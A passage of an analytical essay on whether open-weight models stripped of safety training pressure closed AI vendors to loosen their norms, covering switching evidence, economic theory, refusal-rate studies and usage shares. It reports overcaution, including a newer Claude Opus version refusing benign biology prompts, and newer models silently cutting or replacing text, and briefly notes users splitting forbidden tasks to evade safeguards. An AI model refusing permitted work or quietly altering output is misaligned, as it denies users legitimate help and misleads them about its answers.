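Closed vendors differ, so a user who dislikes Claude can switch to Gemini, which is simpler than altering a model. The Department of War likewise turned to other vendors, which let it avoid Anthropic's two restrictions without Anthropic having to drop them. Hegseth told Anthropic in their February meeting that he had many other vendors who had never raised its concerns. Google, OpenAI and xAI had by then agreed to let the military use their models for "any lawful purpose", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Pushes Back on Pentagon Pressure to Loosen AI Use Restrictions*. In May, the White House says, the department announced agreements with eight leading AI companies.

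That does limit a vendor's power, but it is less clear how much variety it offers other people. Four large vendors took two positions on these two restrictions, and three of them had adjusted their terms because the customer asked. The differences were also in military contracts, so they don't show whether Gemini is more willing than Claude to discuss abortion or describe a stabbing.

The refusal rates that Dai and colleagues measured on Wikipedia text are closer to ordinary use. The strictest system refused less than 4% of the time, about three times as often as the most permissive one. On that test, switching between the two would have changed the number of refusals a user saw by less than three per hundred requests. This may understate how much the systems vary, because they can all answer a request and still differ in what they emphasise or leave out.

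On some subjects, vendors are trying to become more alike. Anthropic is drafting a common scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others for judging how serious a bypass of a model's safeguards is, and says it will work towards a shared, voluntary standard for security and testing. It wants the eventual rules to apply equally to all developers of frontier models. Shared standards make sense for hacking, since a criminal would otherwise go to the laxest vendor, but they also mean a programmer with a harmless request may meet much the same filter at every vendor.

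An assistant becomes more useful to a person over months as it builds up a history of their conversations and corrections, and Stanger points out that people who leave for a rival also lose this history. She describes someone who cannot leave as "a subject" rather than a citizen, and she wants people to be able to take this context with them, as they would take a phone number from one carrier to another.

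Stanger's claim that users have "no exit" goes too far. Anyone can open an account with a rival today and paste in old instructions and the conversations that matter most. They lose the rest, including whatever the first assistant had picked up without being told. Stanger offers no measure of how many people stay for this reason, and someone who only asks for recipes would lose very little. For someone who has spent a year on a novel or a legal dispute with one assistant, the loss could easily outweigh an occasional annoying refusal. That person would lose just as much by switching to an altered open-weight model, so the exit that the objection relies on is harder too.

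Stanger proposes building AI services that neither a vendor nor a lone hobbyist controls. Public libraries and similar institutions would each run a small system, trained on local records and governed by a local board that must vote to renew it. She estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would cost about $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years. The plan would give people who will never retrain a model some control over norms, though a system such as a historical society's archive assistant would be far from a replacement for ChatGPT.

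Until something of that kind exists, switching vendors helps only where their norms differ. If ChatGPT refuses to explain medication abortion but Gemini will, a patient can switch and get her answer in a minute. If every large vendor refuses, she needs either a service built on an altered model or a vendor with some reason to change its policy.

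## The case that open-weight rivals change closed models indirectly

A service built on an open-weight model with its safety training removed does not directly change ChatGPT or Claude, but it gives their dissatisfied customers an alternative. A vendor that wants to keep those customers may drop a refusal or offer different settings to different people. A patient who has never heard of open weights could then get an answer that the vendor's model used to refuse to give, because other customers were able to leave.

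### From prices to norms

This argument resembles one from economics. In the early 1980s William Baumol and colleagues argued that even a monopolist may have to keep its prices near cost if a rival could enter the market quickly and leave without losing money. Suppose one airline runs the only flights between two towns. If it charges far more than the flights cost, another airline can move a plane onto the route, undercut it, and take the plane elsewhere once fares fall. The first airline knows this, so it keeps its fares down even when no rival has entered. Baumol called such a market contestable. The theory depends on entrants having almost no sunk costs, meaning money they can't get back when they leave.

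Alderson's blog post *Open weights are quietly closing up* applies the idea "loosely" to AI prices. Dozens of companies host open-weight models, generally for less than a tenth of what frontier models cost per token. Alderson thinks a huge number of customers would switch if the closed vendors raised their prices fivefold overnight. Alderson concedes that the theory is not a perfect fit, because training a frontier model is an enormous sunk cost. That cost matters less for a company that only wants to host an altered model, because it can download weights that someone else paid to train, rent computers to run them, and stop renting if business is poor. Such a company still needs someone to keep publishing good weights.

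The argument is weaker for norms than for prices. All customers would like to pay less, but not all of them want a model that refuses less. A school may choose a service because of its refusals, so a vendor that loosens them to keep a novelist could lose the school. Dropping a refusal can also lead to a lawsuit or trouble with regulators, which a price cut rarely does. A vendor could instead keep unhappy customers by having the better model, without changing its norms. Alderson compares open-weight models to generic drugs, whose arrival leads drug companies to cut their prices and concentrate on newer treatments that the generics can't match.

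An invented example shows when the threat of losing customers would work. A vendor has 1,000 customers, each worth $20 a month in profit. A certain refusal bothers 100 of them, who don't complain, although each would pay $8 a month to be rid of it. Keeping the refusal is worth $1,200 a month to the vendor because it avoids legal trouble and pleases schools. An altered open-weight model without the refusal costs the same but is weaker. If the difference in quality is worth $15 a month to each of the 100, they stay and the vendor keeps the refusal. If the difference shrinks to $5, all 100 would rather leave. Losing them would cost the vendor $2,000 a month, more than the refusal is worth, so it drops the refusal and they stay.

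So an altered model can affect a closed one even if hardly anyone uses the altered one. But if the refusal were worth $3,000 a month, the vendor would let the 100 customers go. The vendor might do best with an optional setting that lifts the refusal only for people who ask, since it would keep the 100 customers' money and most of the $1,200.

### When the critics leave

Albert Hirschman, another economist, gave a reason to expect the opposite result. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), he wrote that unhappy customers can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). He had been puzzled by Nigeria's state railway, which performed badly for years despite competition from trucks. He concluded that the trucks were part of the reason, because the customers who would have complained most had moved their goods to the roads, and the railway could survive the lost revenue because the state covered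 it. He saw the same danger in state schools when the parents who care most about quality move their children to private ones.

Suppose the invented vendor's 100 unhappy customers do complain, and only 20 have the skill and patience to use an altered model. Those 20 are also the angriest, and each complains four times a month. The other 80 each complain once every four months, so the vendor receives 100 complaints a month in total. If a complaint costs it $15 in staff time and bad publicity, the refusal costs $1,500 a month and is worth only $1,200, so the vendor drops it.

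Suppose the 20 customers leave for an altered model before the vendor drops the refusal. The vendor loses $400 a month in profit, but complaints fall to 20 a month, which cost it $300. Keeping the refusal now costs $700 a month, so the vendor keeps it for the remaining 980 customers, and the rival has made the closed model's norms harder to change.

The main difference between the two examples is how many people can leave. The vendor has to care about losing people if all 100 can leave, but if only the 20 most determined can, their leaving may mostly save it some trouble. The enthusiasts of r/LocalLLaMA look more like the 20. That is a reason to think altered models hosted on an ordinary website would put more pressure on vendors than models people have to install themselves.

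Hirschman's effect is probably weaker for chatbots than for railways or schools, though. People can run a model at home for some tasks and keep paying for ChatGPT for others, and those who leave ChatGPT altogether can still criticise it in public.

### How readily customers switch

The evidence on switching comes mostly from businesses. Menlo Ventures (2025), an investment firm, surveyed 150 technical decision-makers at companies building AI applications. Over the previous year, only 11% had switched vendors, while 66% had moved to a newer model from the same vendor and 23% had not switched models. Menlo invests in Anthropic, which it named the market leader in the survey, so it had an interest in finding that customers stay with a closed vendor.

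A year later, Vercel's *AI Gateway Production Index* (2026) reported much more switching. Vercel runs a gateway that passes requests from companies' software to many models. Among thousands of teams that used the gateway heavily in both June and July 2026, three in four changed at least a tenth of their mix of models between the two months, and three in five changed at least a quarter.

These results conflict less than they appear to, because a team can change its mix by moving from one Claude model to another, which Menlo would not count as switching vendors. Vercel's customers are also likely to switch more than most, because they chose a service where changing models takes one line of code. Neither source covers people who use a chatbot app at home.

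More importantly, neither shows customers leaving because of norms. Menlo found that performance drove their choices, and Vercel attributes those choices to task and price. When Fable 5 came back in July with a stricter filter, its daily use on Vercel's gateway returned almost exactly to its earlier level, though nine in ten of the teams using it were new. Refusals can still count as poor performance if they interrupt someone's work. A programmer whose debugging requests keep going to an older model has a practical reason to try another vendor, whatever she thinks about censorship.

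### Can competition wash out a vendor's choices?

In *The importance of AI character*, MacAskill and Davidson (2026) ask nearly the same question, but they hope that vendors' choices will last. They want vendors to take great care over their models' character, meaning stable dispositions such as honesty and obedience, whether these come from the weights, the system prompt or the filters. The main objection they consider is that this care would be wasted because competition and users will override whatever a vendor chooses. People who fear lock-in might be glad if that were true.

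According to the objection, competition for profit, public approval and military power could push vendors to give their models a narrow range of characters. Models might become as helpful as possible, stop refusing in some settings and perhaps flatter their users. Competition could instead lead to models that each user can customise, including by fine-tuning, according to a footnote, "if open-weight models get close to frontier capability". Users can also ignore a model's advice, split a forbidden task into innocent-looking parts, or rewrite the system prompt.

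Only customisation would give people much choice over norms. If competition pushed every model towards the same best-selling character, vendors would have less control, but a minority that wanted something else would be no better off.

MacAskill and Davidson think the objection has real force, but they make four replies:

- **Competition leaves room for choice.** Claude, Gemini, ChatGPT and Grok differ and all survive. There will probably be only a handful of leading companies, which may copy one another, and at a crucial time there might be just one. AI may also advance too fast for the market to weed out choices that cost a vendor only a little.
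- **Some important choices cost almost nothing.** Constitutional crises are too rare for customers to reward or punish a model's behaviour in one. And people may find a model's encouragement to reflect on their values mildly annoying without changing models over it.
- **Early choices shape later ones.** The public has no firm expectations of AI yet. It might come to expect models with ethical commitments, or models that do anything legal, and companies would then build what people expected. Society might also settle into criticising companies that allow fine-tuning to remove ethical constraints, or into tolerating it.
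- **Powerful governments will make demands anyway.** It would be better to work out in advance which characters a broad coalition could accept than to wait for a chaotic struggle.

The reply about governments is more advice on coping with another constraint than a rebuttal. The reply about mild annoyance gives the strongest reason to doubt that open-weight rivals will loosen closed models, because customers rarely threaten to leave over norms they hardly notice or mind.

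In another footnote, MacAskill and Davidson write that companies building products on top of the leading models could offer a wider range of characters, but that the companies behind the underlying models would ultimately decide how wide. This is true of a product built on Claude but much less true of one built on an open-weight model, so open weights weaken this reply, provided the model is good enough to sell.

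### Revisions of the Model Spec

OpenAI has revised its Model Spec repeatedly since February 2025, sometimes loosening and sometimes tightening its norms. Its *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) announced a version that embraced "intellectual freedom", treating no idea as inherently off limits so long as the model did not cause significant harm. The company credited outside feedback and its own research, including pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed models' behaviour and proposed rules.

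Dai and colleagues note that this revision came shortly after a change of US administration. It also came about three weeks after DeepSeek released R1, the open-weight model that avoided questions about Chinese politics. The timing fits government pressure, fear of an open-weight rival, or a plan OpenAI already had. If R1 influenced the revision, it was probably because it was cheap and capable, since nobody would have switched to it for franker political discussion.

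OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record the later changes. In September 2025 the company replaced its old style of refusal with "safe completion", in which a model helps as far as it safely can. In October it extended its guidance on self-harm to cover signs of delusions and mania, and told models not to encourage users to rely on them emotionally. In December it added stricter rules for users aged 13 to 17, and in August 2026 it clarified how models should relate to teenagers.

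Competition from altered models is a poor explanation for the October and December changes. People already use altered models for erotic role-play, so a vendor worried about losing those users would have had a reason to relax its rules on intimacy. But OpenAI said in January 2026 that it was working towards a version of ChatGPT for adults, on the principle of "treating adults like adults". The optional setting in the invented example would produce this kind of variation, with tighter rules for teenagers and looser ones for adults, but closed rivals or customer demand could explain it just as well.

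OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) lists what usually leads to revisions: public feedback, problems found internally, policy changes, and new abilities and products. It does not mention rivals. This is weak evidence that they don't matter, because few companies publicly admit that a competitor forced them to change, and complaints from customers who are about to leave may be counted as public feedback. OpenAI also says in the document that it wants to maintain its "license to operate," which gives it a reason to pay attention to governments and public opinion.

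### The return of GPT-4o

The clearest case of users changing what a closed vendor offered began in August 2025. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it removed older models from ChatGPT, including GPT-4o, whose warmth many people loved. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety and depression. Complaints filled a question-and-answer session with Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Within days, OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying customers, amid what *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) calls a backlash. VentureBeat reported that Altman promised plenty of notice before removing the model again.

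Some users cancelled (exit) and many complained (voice). Those who left could find another friendly chatbot, but no open-weight rival could offer GPT-4o, the one they most wanted, because OpenAI has never published its weights. A cancelled subscription costs OpenAI the same whether the customer goes to Claude, an altered model or nothing at all, so open-weight models may have added a little to the pressure, though no one could tell.

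The victory lasted about six months. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave users 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It explained that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day, but on a service with hundreds of millions of users, that could be several hundred thousand people. OpenAI said business and education customers could keep the model in their custom versions of ChatGPT until 3 April.

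OpenAI said that feedback about GPT-4o had directly shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic the model sounds. But some users told Fortune (2026) and others online that GPT-5.2 was not the same, partly because of new guardrails that detect signs of health problems and discourage close relationships with the model. Many of these users had wanted GPT-4o because they were attached to it.

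### Have refusals fallen?

If the option of switching to open-weight models were steadily loosening closed ones, refusals should have fallen over the past few years, and several comparisons suggest that they have. The Future of Free Speech (2025), a think tank at Vanderbilt University, put 64 lawful but controversial requests to each of eight models and found lower refusal rates than in a similar test in 2024. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026), which tested models that handle images as well as text, found that newer GPT and Claude models refused substantially less often than their predecessors.

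Dai and colleagues also found that refusals to repeat Wikipedia articles fell sharply at OpenAI, from 3.9% for GPT-4.1 to 1.2% for GPT-5. But 69.8% of GPT-4.1's refusals gave the article's length as the reason, compared with only 5.2% of GPT-5's. Without those refusals, the rates would be about 1.2% and 1.1%, so nearly all of the apparent loosening disappears. Length may not always have been the real reason, since GPT-4.1 repeated many very long articles without trouble. The count also leaves out answers that cut or replace part of the text without notice, which Dai and colleagues say are increasingly common in newer models such as GPT-5.

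Other results show some closed models refusing more over time. *RefusalBench* (2026) gave 141 biology prompts to three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus. Versions 4.5 and 4.6 behaved almost identically. Version 4.7 refused 23 prompts that the earlier versions had answered, and answered none that they had refused. Of those 23, 21 were benign, and the new version was no better at catching harmful requests. Dai and colleagues recorded a rise within a single model. GPT-4.1's refusals of prompts about Israel's global image went from 20% to 60% over two weeks in August 2025, while GPT-5's did not rise.

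SpeechMap, a volunteer project, asks models to write about contentious subjects and scores how often they fully comply. In April 2025 it found that OpenAI's models had become less likely to answer political prompts over time, though GPT-4.1 improved slightly, according to dev.ua, a Ukrainian technology site. The scores call for some caution because another AI model grades the answers for compliance. When SpeechMap replaced that grader in 2026, Anthropic's overall score fell from 42.9 to 39.3 although its models had not changed.

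The project also recorded something close to competition over norms. xAI's Grok-4-fast scored about 78%, well below the company's usual 90% or more. After SpeechMap published this result, xAI rewrote the model's system prompt and asked for a new test. The model's two versions then scored 94.1% and 97.9%. Around the same time, the French company Mistral took first place with an open-weight model that scored 98.1%, just ahead of Grok 4. xAI seems to have responded more to the publicity than to Mistral. Mistral's model was already permissive at release, so this competition did not depend on anyone removing safety training.

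Open-weight models are not always more permissive than closed ones. The Future of Free Speech found that an open-weight model from Alibaba was the most restrictive on sensitive subjects of the eight it assessed. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech* (2026) reports that major models, including ones from DeepSeek and Meta as well as from closed vendors, were significantly less likely to criticise governments that restrict free expression. Someone who wants a satirical poem about such a government may therefore gain nothing by switching to an open-weight model unless she finds an altered one.

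Governments can also stop a vendor from giving its customers what they want. SpeechMap's *Algorithmic Prior Restraint* argues that Anthropic can no longer meaningfully loosen Fable 5's hacking filter, because US officials reviewed the filter before the model returned. Early tests found changes in only a small fraction of SpeechMap's prompts, which are mostly not about hacking. But if the argument is right, Anthropic would have to keep the filter even if large numbers of customers left over it.

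Anthropic's success counts against the idea that customers punish strict vendors. It has been near the bottom of SpeechMap's rankings, yet it took in more money than any other vendor on Vercel's gateway in July 2026. The biggest use of that gateway is writing code, and programmers rarely ask for the kind of political argument that SpeechMap tests. If most of a vendor's income comes from programmers, it can afford to lose many of the customers who mind its refusals.

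## How much AI use removal reaches

Removing an open-weight model's safety training directly affects only the people who use the altered copy. How much AI use this covers depends on how much of all use goes to open-weight models, and how much of that goes to altered copies. Estimates of the open-weight share range from about 4% to 78%, largely because they cover different users and count different things. No one has measured how much open-weight use goes to altered copies.

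### Chatbot users

Most people who use chatbots use a closed model. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* reported 1.2 billion weekly users in September 2026. A month later, according to the trade site PPC Land, Alphabet said its Gemini app had passed 1 billion monthly users. Adding the two figures would count many people twice, and Alphabet's figure counts someone who opens Gemini once a month the same as someone who uses it daily. *Report Puts AI At 76B Monthly Sessions, Drops Search Engine Comparison* (Southern, 2026) gives an estimate of 76 billion AI sessions a month.

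DeepSeek runs the best-known chatbot site built on an open-weight model. Similarweb, which estimates website traffic, put DeepSeek's share of visits to the major chatbot sites at 4% around spring 2026, down from 6% a year earlier. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's web traffic share dropped from 78% to 54% in one year* lists the other shares as 53.7% for ChatGPT, 26.7% for Gemini, nearly 8% for Claude and about 3% for Grok.

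Constantin (2026), in *AI search is fragmenting, ageing and filling with ads*, describes a fast-growing market that is splitting among more products. Most of the split has been among closed vendors. ChatGPT's share of visits fell by 24 percentage points in a year, yet the combined share of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude rose slightly, from 86.3% to about 88%. People who left ChatGPT that year probably went to Gemini much more often than to DeepSeek.

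Many people who visit DeepSeek also use a closed service. *How people are using GenAI chatbots*, by the OECD's AI team, estimates that about 28% of the population in 37 countries visited ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini in January 2026, up from roughly 18% a year before, counting people who used more than one only once. It concludes that these three sites cover essentially all users of chatbot websites in those countries, because people who use another chatbot almost always use one of the three as well. People who use an open-weight chatbot in addition to a closed one are still exposed to the closed vendor's norms.

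The 37 countries do not include China, which is a serious gap because Chinese companies publish many of the leading open-weight models. The web estimates also leave out phone apps and models inside other products, so they would not count someone who practises Spanish with an app that runs on DeepSeek, perhaps without knowing it.

Even the 4% is almost no evidence of how much AI use removal reaches, because visitors to DeepSeek's site use DeepSeek's own copy of the model, with whatever norms the company has given it.

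### Business traffic

Companies that build software on AI models use open-weight ones far more, and their use has grown quickly. Open-weight models processed 11% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway in April 2026 and 29% in June, but received less than 4% of spending, according to Vercel's *Open-weight models surge to 29% of volume, price per token flattens* (2026). Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) puts their July share at 36% of tokens and 8.6% of spending.

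August brought a larger jump. Vaughan-Nichols (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead*, reports that open-weight models accounted for 56% of tokens and 14% of spending that month, and 62% of tokens on 22 August alone. That daily share was a record at the time, but not an outlier. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports an average of about half of all tokens over the latest two months, and by 19 October heise online (2026) was reporting a share above 70%.

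OpenRouter, another gateway, shows the same rise from a higher starting point. According to OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026), open-weight models handled 31% of its tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78% in the week of 23 November 2026. Closed models still accounted for nearly three-quarters of spending.

Menlo's 2025 survey found a much lower share. The companies surveyed ran about 13% of their daily AI workloads on open models, down from 19% six months earlier. Timing partly explains the gap, because Menlo ran its survey before most of the growth on the gateways. It can't fully explain it, because the gateways also differed from each other at the same time. In December 2025, OpenRouter's open-weight share was 31%, while Vercel's was still below 10%. The two companies offer much the same service, so the difference must come largely from who their customers are and how each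 company counts.

### Who is missing from the gateway figures

A company that wants only Claude can buy it directly from Anthropic and has little need of a gateway such as OpenRouter. Gateways attract people who mix models or look for the cheapest one, and those people are more likely than most to try open weights. An earlier study, OpenRouter's *State of AI*, called its traffic "a representative cross-section" of how people use language models. Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025) disagreed in *Economies of Open Intelligence*, and decided against using OpenRouter's data because its users and selection of models are limited and its figures favour models that are hard to get elsewhere. OpenRouter now concedes that it "isn't the whole market".

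OpenRouter also handled far less traffic than OpenAI's API in late 2025. *State of AI* (Aubakirova and Midha, 2025) reports that OpenAI's API averaged about 8.6 trillion tokens a day in October, while OpenRouter handled just over 1 trillion a day in late November. OpenRouter's newer report gives 5.4 trillion for the whole first week of December, or less than 0.8 trillion a day. Adding OpenAI's API traffic to OpenRouter's would have cut the open-weight share from 31% to about 3%, even without counting ChatGPT. OpenRouter has since grown to 250 trillion tokens a week, but there is no equally recent figure from OpenAI to update the comparison.

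The gateways miss a lot of open-weight use too. Fireworks, a company that hosts open-weight models, says it processes more than 40 trillion tokens a day, more than OpenRouter's entire daily traffic in late November. Amazon and Microsoft probably host a great deal as well, but Lambert (2026, *How big is the open model economy today?*) has not seen either publish a breakdown. Lambert, who maintains a public dashboard of open-model data, still calls every available measure of adoption "incredibly imprecise". No gateway or host counts the tokens when people run a model on their own computers.

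Longpre and colleagues counted downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models. Their data cover 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models between June 2020 and August 2025. These include downloads by hobbyists whom the gateways miss, but they don't show how much each model is used. A single download may be one person trying a model for ten minutes or a company running it for a million customers. Software also inflates the counts. One popular program for running models downloads a small, old model during routine tests, though hardly anyone uses that model for anything else. Longpre and colleagues reduced the problem by counting one download per user per day and, for their estimates of genuine popularity, ignoring downloads of models more than a year old.

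### Tokens, money and people

Open-weight models have a large share of tokens and a small share of spending because they are cheap. Vaughan-Nichols calculates that a closed token on Vercel's gateway cost about 7.8 times as much as an open-weight one in August. Companies send routine, high-volume work to DeepSeek and pay Anthropic for work where mistakes have serious consequences. Vercel calculates spending by valuing every request at the list price, so closed vendors' true share of spending is lower if they give their big customers larger discounts than DeepSeek does.

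Neither measure counts the people a model's norms affect, and tokens are an especially poor guide now that agents use most of them. An agent is a program that calls a model repeatedly to finish a task, usually resending its earlier instructions, files and results each time. In November, accounts that behaved like agents sent 79% of OpenRouter's tokens but made only 21% of its requests. The average agent request in October contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 for a request from an account that behaved like a person. At those averages, a coding agent that takes 100 steps to fix a bug uses as many tokens as about 2,500 human requests. People may never read most of that text, and the model's views on abortion or a disputed election are unlikely to come up.

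OpenRouter attributes much of the growth in open-weight use to agents. So the jump from 31% to 78% shows that open-weight models have become good enough for a lot of paid work, which makes them more credible rivals to closed ones. It is much weaker evidence that people now get their answers about medicine or politics from open-weight models.

Some of this traffic does reach the public. In June, consumer products accounted for 43% of the tokens on Vercel's gateway. In July, DeepSeek's share of the tokens used by personal assistants more than tripled, while Google's fell by more than half. The companies that built these assistants chose a new model, and their users got different norms without doing anything. This is a small example of the route Peter hoped for, in which an organisation does the work once for everybody, although the norms were probably still DeepSeek's.

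### From open-weight to altered models

Most businesses use open-weight models through a host, and the developer's safety training often comes with them. This is especially likely for the models in Vercel's figures, because its token and spending shares cover only four developers serving their own models: DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot and Z.ai. These developers have little reason to strip out their own safety training. The shares leave out models such as Alibaba's Qwen and Google's Gemma, so the true open-weight share in July was probably above Vercel's 36%. Any real use of altered models on Vercel's gateway that month was probably in the traffic that figure leaves out.

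Other hosts do run models that their customers have changed. Fireworks says that more than 95% of its traffic goes to models specialised on customers' own data. Some of these customers may have removed norms they disliked, but we can't tell how many from this figure, because customers can also specialise models for reasons unrelated to refusals. A bank, for example, might train a model to sort loan applications and still want it to refuse to insult customers or give them tips on tax evasion.

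People make altered models in large numbers. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (10a Labs, 2026) found 3,471 original ones published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026. Of all the entries it identified, including repackaged copies, 41% had 3 to 8 billion parameters, small enough for many home computers. The number of models is weak evidence of how much people use them, because a few may be very popular while thousands go unused.

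We have no measurement of the altered share, so we can only calculate removal's reach for assumed values, and the table uses three. The reach is the share of all tokens that go to open-weight models multiplied by the share of those tokens that go to altered models. If these shares are 36% and 5%, removal reaches 0.36 × 0.05, or 1.8%, of all tokens.

| Measure | Open-weight share | Reach if 1% is altered | Reach if 5% is altered | Reach if 20% is altered |
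|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens, July 2026 (Vercel) | 36% | 0.36% | 1.8% | 7.2% |
| Spending, July 2026 (Vercel) | 8.6% | 0.09% | 0.43% | 1.7% |
| Tokens, August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols) | 56% | 0.56% | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Spending, August 2026 (Vaughan-Nichols) | 14% | 0.14% | 0.7% | 2.8% |
| Tokens, late November 2026 (OpenRouter) | 78% | 0.78% | 3.9% | 15.6% |

Removal's reach depends less on the growth of open-weight models than on the share of their use that goes to altered versions, which nobody knows. Going from the July row to the November row roughly doubles the reach, while going from the 1% column to the 20% column multiplies it by twenty. For business traffic, the 1% column seems closer to the truth, since the developers run many of these models themselves and most companies have little to gain from removing refusals. Even in that column, the spending rows may be too high, because they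 assume that altered models take the same share of open-weight spending as of open-weight tokens. If altered models tend to be small, their share of spending is probably lower, since small models are usually cheap to run.

Consumer use looks even less promising. If a fifth of visits to DeepSeek's site went instead to a site running an altered model, removal would reach 0.8% of visits to chatbot sites. Altered models could account for well over 20% of AI use on home computers, since many members of r/LocalLLaMA wanted models without a company's norms. Nobody knows how much of the world's AI use takes place on home computers, but it is surely a small part.

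### How large a share would be enough

A single altered copy shows that a norm can be removed, and a vendor may respond to customers who could leave even if they stay. For the beliefs of a whole society, the share of AI use that removal reaches matters more. In *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026) of Google DeepMind offer a way to think about this, using a mathematical model in which each person has a personal AI assistant and a position in a space of possible values.

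At every step, four things change a person's values. There are small random changes, a pull towards the average of the person's friends, and a pull towards the values that currently work best in the surrounding society. The fourth is a pull towards the assistant's picture of the person's values. That picture is always somewhat out of date, because the assistant builds it from past behaviour. If society changes at a steady speed, a person ends up trailing behind it by

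speed × (α + λ) / (λ × w),

where α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its picture, and w is how quickly the person learns from society. In the study's standard settings α and λ are 0.1, w is 0.05 and society moves 0.002 units per step. The person then trails by 0.08 units, compared with 0.04 with no assistant. If the assistant updated its picture five times as fast, the gap would shrink to 0.048.

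So far this is lock-in to a person's own past, and an assistant that keeps up would cure most of it without anyone having to leave a closed service. Tomašev and colleagues also consider a version closer to the fear about vendors, in which a fixed set of developer's values pulls on every assistant. They imagine two groups whose circumstances suit opposite values, +1 and −1, with the developer's values in the middle at 0. The first group settles at

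w / (w + a + 2s),

where a is the developer's pull on people, through their assistants, and s is the pull between the groups. The second group settles at the same distance on the other side. Suppose that w and a are both 0.05 and the groups have no contact, so that s is 0. The first group ends up at 0.5 and the second at −0.5. Each has moved halfway to the developer's position without ever meeting the other.

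Removing safety training protects the people who use the altered models but does almost nothing for everyone else. Suppose, in the same example, that 7.2% of each group use altered models that don't shift their views, and that people don't influence one another. Those 7.2% stay at their original positions while everyone else moves halfway to the middle. The average distance from the middle is then 0.536, compared with 0.5 if no one uses altered models. If only 0.36% use them, the average is 0.502.

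This example has no tipping point, because each extra person who leaves has the same small effect. The feedback loop that Qiu and colleagues modelled does have one, but a 7.2% fall in the number of users would stop the loop only if the product of the terms that drive it were already below about 1.08.

### Influential people

The answer changes if people do influence one another and some have much more influence than others. Tomašev and colleagues simulated a network with random connections and gave 10% of its members assistants with an outdated picture of their users' values. The whole network became about 10% worse at keeping up with changes in society. They then simulated a network where a few people, called hubs, have far more connections than everyone else. When the hubs had the outdated assistants, the damage was much greater because people who listened to the hubs fell behind too.

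These hubs are people, such as a popular broadcaster or a head teacher, not AI services. The study's equation weights each person's lag in proportion to how central they are in the network. The same weighting should apply to people who escape a vendor's norms, although the study did not simulate this. The 7.2% who use altered models would carry 36% of the total weight if they had five times the average influence, and 1.4% if they had a fifth of the average.

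Who uses altered models may matter more than how many people do. A screenwriter who drafts a series with one can bring franker dialogue to millions of viewers who have only used ChatGPT. A hobbyist who uses one for private role-play escapes the norms just as completely, but doesn't influence anyone else. Closed models can also spread their influence through the journalists, teachers and civil servants who draft their work with them. The usage figures don't show which of these groups use altered models.

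The study is a rough guide at best. It gives everyone an assistant and the same settings, and it leaves out the case where one company's update changes hundreds of millions of assistants on the same day. It also assumes that influence always draws people closer, though a preachy chatbot might push some users the other way. It treats keeping up with society as good, but Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that society can change for the worse, for instance by eroding human rights, and that an assistant that held people to their old values might then protect them.

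In their model, people use an assistant less the more its values differ from their own. This points to a problem with relying on exit, because the wish to leave is strongest at the start and fades as the vendor's norms take hold. In the two-group example, someone who starts at 1 has an assistant at about 0.5, halfway to the developer's values, and with the study's standard settings the chance of using it is about 29%. Once that person has drifted to 0.5, the assistant is at 0.25, so the disagreement has halved and the chance of using it is 73%. If few people use altered models ten years from now, people may be content with the norms of closed models, or those norms may have changed what people want, and we could not tell which from usage figures alone.

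## How far open-weight models trail, and whether releases will continue

People who leave a closed model for an altered open-weight one usually get a weaker model. How much weaker depends on the capability lag, which is how long open-weight models take to reach a level of ability after closed models do. Estimates for 2026 range from about four to ten months. A short lag helps only if developers keep publishing weights, and some of the companies with the best open-weight models now attach more conditions to them.

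### How researchers measure the lag

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimated in October 2025 that the best open-weight models trailed the frontier by an average of three months, and in May 2026 it raised the estimate to four. Both estimates use its Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmark tests into one score. The average gap was about 7 points in the first estimate and 8 in the second. For comparison, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a leading model of June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

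For the second estimate, the researchers calculated the lag for each day from 1 January to 28 May and averaged the results. They took the highest-scoring open-weight model on each day and looked back for the last date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. The lag was the time since that date.

The estimated lag depends heavily on what "not significantly better" means. Scores from a limited set of tests are uncertain, so the researchers recalculated the index many times from randomly resampled results. They counted an open-weight model as having caught up if it beat the older model in at least 5% of the recalculations, so a model that is probably worse could still count. When they required the open-weight model to have the higher score, the lag rose to six months.

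Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, was the best open-weight model in late May, with a score of 151.6. The first model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), released on 18 November 2025, so by the strict rule K2.6 was just over six months behind on 28 May. If the looser rule treats K2.6 as a plausible match for every model up to GPT-5.2 Pro (154.2), the first clearly better model was GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and the lag was under four months.

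We can also estimate the lag by dividing the gap in points by the frontier's rate of improvement. According to Epoch AI, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so a gap of 8 points is about seven months. This is closer to six months than to four because the calculation, like the strict rule, compares the scores themselves, without counting uncertainty in the open-weight model's favor. It differs slightly from the strict rule's result because 14 points a year is an average, while the frontier moves in jumps. Someone deciding whether to leave ChatGPT wants a model that is as good, not one that might be, so six or seven months seems the more useful figure.

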